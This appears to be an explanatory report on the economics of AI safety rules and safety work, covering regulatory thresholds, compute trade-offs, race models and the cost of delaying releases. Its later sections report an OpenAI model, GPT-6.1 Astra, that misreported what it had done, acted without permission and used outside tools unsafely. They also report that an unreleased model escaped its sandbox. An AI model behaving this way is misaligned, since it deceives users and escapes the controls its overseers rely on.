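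The case against the EU's rules is stronger, because their computing threshold can apply to companies with almost no revenue. If testing a model to the required standard cost $2 million, a start-up that had spent $14 million on training would pay 14% more. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the increase would be 0.2%. A small company can avoid the expense by training a smaller model, but its product might be worse.

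There is a safety argument for the EU's approach, though, because revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's model is, even if it is a good measure of what the company can afford. Z.AI's model can compete with leading American ones at finding software flaws, but at its revenue for the first half of 2026, the company would stay below the $500 million line, so it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or summarise catastrophic risks. If it had used fewer than 10^26 calculations, it wouldn't even have to publish the basic report.

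California's legislators recognised this gap. They wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need further legislation. Closing the gap would mean either making small developers pay for work they can barely afford or finding someone else to pay. Governments could, for example, test small developers' models at public expense, as they already do for some large developers.

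### Developers just above a threshold

Rules that become stricter above a certain firm size can discourage growth. Trebbi and colleagues cite research, mostly from Europe, that found too many firms below these thresholds and too few medium-sized ones. Some of those firms presumably chose to stay small.

A developer whose revenue passes $500 million could briefly be worse off for having grown. Suppose it keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, slightly more than MiniMax does. It would need another $25 million in revenue to cover the $5 million cost of the additional duties. With revenue between $500 million and $525 million, it would make less money than if it had stayed just below $500 million.

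A fast-growing AI company passes through that range quickly. If its revenue doubles every year, it grows from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month. Investors are very unlikely to ask such a company to turn customers away to avoid a $5 million bill. The incentive to limit growth is stronger for a company that is growing slowly, or one whose costs would rise by far more than $5 million.

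Developers also get some time to prepare, because the laws apply based on revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that first exceeds $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer in 2028. If its revenue keeps doubling, it will have about $1 billion by then, and the $5 million will be closer to 0.5% of its revenue than 1%. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois delays the first audit requirement until 90 days after a developer qualifies or until January 2028, whichever is later. The drawback is that a company can grow very large during the year it is still exempt.

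The revenue test counts gross revenue rather than profit, so a developer that loses money on every sale can qualify. It also counts affiliates' revenue, so a carmaker or bank has all the duties from its first frontier model, and so does a small laboratory that a large company controls. These newcomers can afford to comply, but a start-up that needs money might have to consider the additional duties before selling control to a large company.

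### Small firms that build on regulated models

Most small AI businesses pay for access to a frontier model or download an open model, then build a product around it, rather than training a frontier model themselves. Under New York's law, a company that only uses, licenses, hosts or builds applications on other companies' models isn't a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

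The rules are less clear for a small company that trains an existing model further. California's and New York's definitions include both the original training and later modifications in a model's total computing, so even a light modification of a frontier model could produce another frontier model. But the definition of a developer also refers to the computing that the person has used, so a company that does only a little extra training is probably not a frontier developer, though a court could disagree. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are more specific, and generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original.

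Small businesses could still pay through higher prices, but the amounts would be tiny. If a developer with revenue of $40 billion passed on the full $5 million, a business that spends $1 million a year on its models would pay an extra $125. A rule that raised per-unit costs would affect the business more. If the rule raised the price of access by 5%, the business would pay an extra $50,000 a year.

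Some costs would reach small businesses as extra work. If a developer responded to a rule by asking its customers to verify their users or keep records, a business with ten employees would have to do roughly the same setup as one with thousands. The laws exempt the small business from the duties they create, but they don't stop a developer from imposing similar ones by contract.

Small businesses also get useful information in return. The EU requires developers to tell the businesses that build on a model what it can and can't do, and the American laws require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A small company that couldn't afford to carry out those assessments can read the summaries for free before choosing a model.

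## Why can safety still be expensive for a large developer?

Two safety costs remain a heavy burden however large a developer becomes. Safety work uses computing power that could otherwise train better models or serve customers, and when chips are scarce, those uses can be worth far more than the chips cost. Safety work can also delay a release, which postpones the revenue from the new model. Both costs tend to grow with the company, so it can't spread them over more sales as it does with salaries.

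### Computing that a developer can't simply buy

The opportunity cost of a resource is what it would have earned or produced in its best other use. If a developer can rent as many chips as it wants, using one for safety research costs it only the rent, because it can rent another to serve its customers. If no more chips are available, every chip used for safety research leaves one fewer for everything else.

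Leading developers have often been short of chips. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for OpenAI's new Astra model was so high in September 2026 that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that demand for its computing has historically exceeded what it had available. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, infers that Anthropic sells less than customers would buy so that it can keep chips for research. If so, Anthropic values using those chips for research more than the revenue they would earn from customers.

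That revenue may be several times the price of the chips. Gan estimates that at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. If that share held in the second quarter, about $1.5 billion of its $5.6 billion computing bill brought in $11.6 billion of revenue, or nearly $8 for each dollar. The customers a company turns away probably pay less than this average, but moving a dollar's worth of chips from customers to safety research could still cost several dollars in sales.

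The price of extra chips is another guide to the cost of safety research, since Anthropic has had to rent some at short notice for much more than it pays under long contracts. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour under a long contract and $5 at short notice. Cancelling one chip-hour of safety research would then save $5, even if the research ran on a $2 chip, because the company could rent one fewer $5 chip for that hour.

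A shortage of chips matters little for a small, fixed piece of work. A test that uses $1 million of computing might cost $8 million in lost sales, which is 0.02% of revenue for a developer earning $40 billion. The shortage matters much more for work that takes the same share of chips from other uses however large the developer is, such as monitoring its own agents, or safety research if it keeps the roughly 6% share of research computing that Anthropic reported. A manager who is short of chips has a reason to refuse a safety team's request, as managers at OpenAI did despite the company's 20% pledge.

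### Who should give up the computing?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare two sources of extra computing for safety. In the model, a single developer's total computing doubles every six months. The developer starts with 50% of its computing in capability research (work that makes models more powerful), 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. The 5% is a reasonable assumption. If research took 73% of Anthropic's computing and safety took 6% of that, safety would take about 4% of the total.

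The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that can automate programming to one that outperforms top human experts. With the original split, this period lasts 18 months. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan uses a 75% probability of that loss if the developer doesn't change the split, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25%.

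Half of the risk builds up over time, because a dangerous model has more chances to do harm the longer it runs. The other half comes from each step to a more capable model, however quickly the developer takes it. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. Extra computing has diminishing returns in both safety and capability research. Halving the computing for capability research slows it by about 29%. Doubling safety's share of computing from 5% to 10% speeds up learning about safety by only a fifth, partly because half of that learning needs no dedicated computing.

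If the computing for safety comes from customers' share, new models arrive on schedule but customers can use them less. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their computing but wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the end of the takeoff period, when capability research stops and its chips may become available to them.

Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous step, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models. With Gan's numbers, the extra time outweighs the longer exposure, so moving a unit of computing to safety removes 25% more risk when it is taken from capability research than when it is taken from serving customers.

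Gan compares sources by dividing the risk removed by the value of the services customers lose. The developer should use the source with the higher ratio. The figures below are in the model's own units and start with safety already receiving about 15% of computing.

| Who gives up the computing | Risk removed | Services lost | Risk removed per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 3.29 | 39.3 | 0.084 |
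| Capability research, if customers can later use its chips | 4.10 | 66.1 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 4.10 | 37.1 | 0.111 |

The answer therefore depends on how useful the chips are once capability research ends. If customers would then receive more than 63.5% of all computing, delaying that point would deprive them of a lot, so the developer loses less by taking computing from them now. Below that share, it loses less by slowing capability research.

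The cost also depends on how computing capability is initially split between research and serving customers. The more research has, the less a small cut slows it. If research has more than 64% of the total, taking computing for safety from research costs less than taking it from customers, even when customers could later use all of research's chips.

Gan compares this 64% with Anthropic's accounts. At most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 was for paying customers, so at least 73% went to other uses. Gan concludes that Anthropic should find more computing for safety by slowing capability research, not by rationing customers who already can't buy all they want. However, the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety work. If those took 10 of the 73 percentage points, capability research would have 63%, just below the 64%. The share also changes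 quickly. Gan cites estimates for OpenAI of about three quarters in 2024 and about half in 2025.

Anthropic's accounts also suggest that filters cost it less than the earlier illustration assumed. Computing cost 48% of its revenue in the second quarter. If at most 27% of that spending was for paying customers, serving them cost no more than about 13% of revenue, compared with 30% in the illustration. Filters with a 23.7% overhead would then have cost about 3% of revenue, plus the cost of filtering free users' requests.

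The result also depends on how much each further cut hurts customers. Demirer and colleagues measured a weak response to price in the short run. In Gan's model, a response that weak means that further cuts soon hurt customers a lot, which strongly favours slowing capability research instead. A stronger response in the long run would weaken this conclusion.

### How much risk the extra computing removes

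In the main simulations, customers can lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If safety gets a constant 14.8% of computing and the customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%, the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 58%.

Spending the same allowance early works better. Among the plans that take computing only from customers, the best one Gan found starts by giving safety research more than a third of all computing, then cuts that share back to 5% by the midpoint of capability development. This plan lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51%. Knowledge gained early protects against almost all of the later danger, and customers give up less because models are weaker and computing is less plentiful at that stage. When the probability starts at 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

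Slowing capability research as well lowers the 51% chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. It helps much more if customers can lose six times as much computing. In that case, taking computing only from customers leaves a 30% chance of catastrophe. Slowing capability research too reduces this to 21% if customers can later use the chips, and to 14.5% if they can't.

Gan assumed the original risk and most of the numbers that determine how it changes, so these probabilities are not forecasts. The model also has only one developer, and it represents rivals only by a rule that no new capability may arrive more than 12 months late. A real rival might speed up when it saw the developer slow down.

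Industry agreements have so far not addressed who should give up the computing. Gan points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, commits them to monitoring their models but does not specify how much computing they must devote to safety research.

### When cheaper computing makes a race less safe

If computing is the problem, making it cheaper might seem to be the solution. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that it can make a disaster more likely. In their model, developers race to build a powerful AI. Each buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster hurts everyone. A developer's odds of avoiding disaster are

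s = A × X^α / p^θ

where X is the computing it uses for safety, p is its model's performance and A is the productivity of safety work. The exponent α measures how much safety improves with computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high θ means a high safety tax. Performance itself grows as the computing spent on it to the power β.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that cheap chips lead a developer to double its computing for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19%. If θ is 1.5, they get 16% worse, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, more expensive computing makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. When chips are expensive, developers may spend less on safety and still be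 safer, because they also build weaker models.

When only one developer receives a discount, a small discount can reduce safety, but a large enough one makes a safe outcome almost certain. Rivals can no longer keep up, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that earned more from every improvement would have a reason to keep pursuing improvements even without rivals.

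Which developer should get a moderate discount depends on θ. In one of the paper's examples, one developer gets twice as much performance from the same computing, and the discount halves the price of chips. When θ is high enough that better performance makes safety considerably harder, it is safer to give the discount to the stronger developer than to the weaker one, because a wider lead relieves the pressure to cut corners. If θ is very high, giving no discount is safest. If θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better, since falling further behind would tempt it to neglect safety. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them.

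Large developers can sign long contracts for cheap chips, which probably works like a moderate discount. In this model, such a discount would reliably make the race safer only if it gave one developer a secure lead. No developer seems to have a secure lead, judging by how often the top model on OpenRouter changed in 2025.

### What a month's delay costs

A developer that delays a new model keeps selling its old ones, so it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought. Suppose that a developer earns $40 billion a year and that a new model would increase this by 10%. It earns about $3.3 billion a month, so a month's delay costs it $333 million in sales. If serving customers takes 30% of revenue, it also avoids $100 million in costs, and its net loss is $233 million. As a share of yearly revenue, the loss is

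loss = g × (1 − c) × m / 12

where g is the increase in revenue from the new model, c is the share of revenue spent on serving customers, and m is the delay in months. The developer's size isn't in the formula, so the share is the same for all three developers below.

| Yearly revenue | Loss from a month's delay | Share of yearly revenue | Share taken by a $300 million safety programme |
|---|---|---|---|
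| $40 billion | $233 million | 0.6% | 0.75% |
| $2 billion | $11.7 million | 0.6% | 15% |
| $100 million | $0.6 million | 0.6% | 300% |

A six-week delay costs the largest developer more than the whole safety programme does in a year, while a month's delay costs the smallest developer almost nothing compared with the programme.

A small developer could still suffer more from delay. If it has only one product, a better model might double its revenue, and a month's wait would cost 5.8% of a year's revenue. It may also run out of money. At its recent rate of losses, MiniMax had enough cash for about 27 months, so a three-month delay would use a ninth of that.

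If safety checks make every release a month late, the developer is always a month behind where it would otherwise be. If new models add 2% to its revenue each month, it loses about 2% of its revenue for as long as the lag lasts.

The example also leaves out customers who move to a rival while they wait. If 2% of the $40 billion developer's customers left for a year, it would lose another $800 million in sales, more than twice the direct cost of the month's delay. If its rivals had to wait too, fewer customers would have a better model to move to.

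Experience can shorten the wait. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike describes how the time for OpenAI's alignment work after GPT-3 fell from nine months to three. At the rate in the example, that drop would be worth 3.5% of a year's revenue.

Money can't shorten safety work indefinitely, because many of the steps have to happen in order. For example, people can't compare a model's answers until the model has learned to produce reasonable ones. Leike also expected developers to need AI's help with evaluation once models could do tasks that people struggle to judge. Developers were still building the tools for that when he wrote.

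### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, calls this a rare case of a major developer cancelling a release over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

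The model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), it had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. The company couldn't easily remove that behaviour without losing some of the persistence, which customers would have paid for.

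OpenAI hasn't published what cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. Customers could still buy these, so OpenAI lost only the revenue the new model would have added. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised revenue by 5%, each month without it cost about 0.4% of a year's sales, which is about $55 million at OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion and considerably more at its present size. Cancelling a finished model also wastes part of the money spent training it, though some of the work may help with the next one.

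Safety concerns have delayed training as well as releases. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In late September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

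A pause in training can delay every later model, so it may cost more than delaying a single release. If the training chips can also run existing models, a company that has been turning subscribers away can recover part of the loss by using the chips to serve them. This won't always be possible. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic warns that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

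### Do large developers have any slack?

A large developer can easily pay for safety staff, tests and efficient filters. But industry insiders quoted in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) doubt that developers can reconcile safety with the race to build better models. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars, which only steadily improving models could justify. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years. Developers have to earn that money back while cheaper open models compete for their customers.

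Even under these pressures, a large developer can have computing available for safety research. Anthropic used at least 73% of its computing budget for something other than serving paying customers. It could have moved some of that to safety research without losing current sales, though it would have given up some progress in capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that the leading companies should stop using their computing power to improve models, even though this would force a slowdown. Companies are unlikely to agree if they expect their rivals to keep improving their models.

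OpenAI's behaviour supports both views. It shelved a model and paused training, which a company with no slack could not have done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said shifting attention to safety would have a cost but be worth it to maintain confidence in American developers. But he also told staff that he might try to coordinate a pause with rivals. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. It says that the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary.

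The Astra case suggests that a large developer can afford a short delay, at least when it has other strong models to sell. A long delay would be much harder to bear alone. In the earlier example, a six-month delay would cost 3.5% of a year's revenue even if no customers left, and many probably would. If new models replaced old ones as quickly as they did on OpenRouter in 2025, the developer would be selling an outdated product by then.

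Shared rules would reduce that loss only against rivals that followed them. American developers can't count on their government to impose a slowdown soon, since President Trump has repeated that he won't slow AI down. For now, a large developer that wants to wait has to accept falling behind to some degree.
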